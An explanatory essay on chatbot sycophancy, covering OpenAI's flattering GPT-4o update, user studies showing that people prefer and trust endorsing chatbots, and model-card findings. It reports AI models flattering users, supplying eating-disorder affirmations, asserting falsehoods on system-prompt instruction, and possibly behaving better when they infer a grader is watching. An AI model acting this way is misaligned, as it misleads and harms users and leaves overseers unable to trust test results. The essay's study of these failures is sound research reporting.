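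ChatGPT's flattery had become a public embarrassment. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that somebody posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and that it supplied them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote on April 30 that several journalists had already contacted him about the story, and he found OpenAI's first post rather thin. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and that nobody was accountable for it.

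The test users had liked the same model. One likely reason for the difference is that they were judging answers to their own messages, while after the launch people could also read one another's. A compliment that pleases its recipient can look ridiculous in a screenshot, especially next to others like it. OpenAI's posts don't include data that could confirm this. Users who at first enjoyed being told they had asked a "brilliant question" may also have grown tired of hearing it. This fits OpenAI's statement in its first post that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

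OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of a released chatbot exploiting an approval signal, but it can't show how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its two posts about the update reports repeating the training without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same.

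It was also an unusual social sanction, because ChatGPT learned nothing from the people who mocked and criticized it. OpenAI's staff responded to the criticism by rewriting the model's instructions and then replacing it with an older model. OpenAI also changed its own procedures. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let personality problems block a release even when the user data look good.

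### What people think of an agreeable adviser

Whether approval will keep pushing chatbots towards flattery depends on how users normally respond to being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

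| What users described | Human endorsement | Models' endorsement, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | "48% higher" |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts | Not given | 47% |

The "48% higher" figure is ambiguous, but it probably means 48 percentage points, because the paper's chart marks each model's gap as a difference from the human rate of 39%. On that reading, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions. If the figure were a relative increase, they would have endorsed about 58%. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice.

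The second row has a zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had judged against the author. An individual reader would sometimes have sided with the author, so 51% overstates the gap between a chatbot and a person. The results show that these models endorse people's conduct more than a crowd of internet strangers does, but a loyal friend, who has a friendship to protect, might come closer to the models.

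Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On scales from 1 to 7, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the endorsing one.

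Participants often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest. As in the experiments on ingratiation, people were poor at noticing that they were being flattered. In another of the three experiments, some participants thought the reply came from a person and others thought it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from a person trusted the source more, but flattery swayed both groups' judgment about equally.

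These experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The gap in trust may therefore come as much from dislike of disapproval as from liking for praise. Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the appeal of a flattering chatbot wears off.

A newer study did include a chatbot with its default behavior. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, three of them with different standing instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one to be supportive and gentle, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions.

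| Version of the chatbot | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept pushing back |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one of the versions, and about 200 others used one to get comments on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. A developer seeking higher ratings on these measures would therefore have had a reason to avoid bluntness, but no reason to add more flattery.

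Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest advantage from extra flattery. The participants also never took the quizzes on which the accurate version did well. They saw a chatbot that disagreed about matters of opinion and held its position, which can be annoying whether or not the chatbot is right, so the results don't show that people dislike accuracy. The versions didn't differ in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were, although people who had talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident. Flattery may do more harm when people discuss a personal conflict, such as a quarrel with a sister, than when they discuss a topic like plastic bags.

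### Current models

Tests of sycophancy measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures: how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoes a user's opinions, and how far it goes to protect a user's self-image. The first measure has to exclude cases where a user's objection leads the model to correct a wrong answer, because that is learning from criticism.

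Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing, became slightly more common, a familiar risk when correcting flattery. OpenAI says that GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The same article reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

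Progress on one kind of honesty doesn't guarantee progress on another. According to the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed in the system prompt to assert something false, it complies more often, provided it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. In doing so it defers to whoever wrote the instructions, who may be a business using the model rather than the person chatting with it.

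Independent tests give mixed results, and most lag behind model releases. Researchers in Würzburg put 192 questions to several chatbots, each from a person who described manipulative, selfish or reckless conduct, justified it and asked for reassurance. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that the chatbots challenged the conduct in nine cases out of ten, but gave way more often in gray areas, such as whether to tell a partner white lies to avoid a fight. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed nearly half of the harmful acts put to them, so the results depend heavily on the choice of questions and models. The models in the Würzburg test were at least a year old by November 2026, when OpenAI had already released GPT-6 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. According to the БНТ Новини report, the newest Gemini model still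 misses the score that Google regards as well balanced.

In an informal test for TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist made false claims about climate change, backed by invented credentials and a made-up study. ChatGPT started out conciliatory but kept to the scientific consensus. When the journalist threatened to leave, it apologized for having been too defensive. The test hints that this kind of deference may now be harder to fix than giving in on the facts. People can also grovel while standing by the facts, and a test that checks only the facts would count that as a success.

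Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Models sometimes refer to a grader during training, too. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 5% of the training episodes that concerned alignment, honesty and harmlessness, and in most long programming tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. The prompts hadn't mentioned a grader, so the model can apparently infer that it is being scored even if the raters are anonymous. Anthropic doesn't think that most of these cases involve gaming the score. Still, they make a good result on a sycophancy test weaker evidence of how a model treats users outside of tests. Similarly, five-year-olds who steal fewer stickers in front of a classmate may not be more honest when alone.

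### Memory, names and consequences

Standard RLHF lacks relationships and reputations, but products have begun to add features that resemble them. ChatGPT, for example, can remember facts about a user across conversations. In a relationship between people, each person knows things about the other and has something to lose. Memory gives the chatbot information about the user, but if the user later feels betrayed by an answer, their anger still doesn't count against it. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model needed information about users to identify those it could mislead. OpenAI says that memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

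Training could take later reactions into account. After the April episode, OpenAI said it was changing its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. The effect depends largely on how a company measures that satisfaction. Checking whether advice worked out would have the advantages of hindsight ratings. Counting return visits may reward flattery even more, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the chatbot that took their side.

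Models also have names, and GPT-4o acquired a reputation much as a person does, through anecdotes, news stories and published tests. But some sources of a model's reputation are not independent of the approval it was trained to get. Public leaderboards such as Arena rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so a habit that appeals to raters can also appeal to voters. Tests that compare a model's answers with an answer key, or with a crowd's verdict on somebody's conduct, are a better check.

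Unlike the model, the company has future dealings to protect. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, following reports in the *Wall Street Journal* that linked long conversations with the model to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The reports don't establish that the chatbot caused these deaths. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, consulted 170 mental-health professionals and added tests for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, other language models grade the company's safety evaluations, so people's disapproval again reaches the model through an automated judge.

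The company is like a dog owner who must pay the neighbors a fine when the dog barks. The fine works if the owner trains the dog, but the dog learns whatever the owner rewards, which may not fix what bothered the neighbors. The owner's effort depends on the size of the fine. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the April episode and now has about 900 million. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but the scandal evidently didn't drive most users away.

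The public doesn't always punish flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warm companion, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Judged by public approval, OpenAI was wrong both to make GPT-4o more agreeable and to remove it.

News of a scandal can also reach later models through their training data. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on public web pages, and the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data very probably include accounts of what happened to GPT-4o. This is rather like gossip, but it is not known whether it changes how the model behaves. To test this, researchers could train two small models on the same text, with every mention of the episode removed for one of them, and compare how often each flatters users before any rater has judged its answers.
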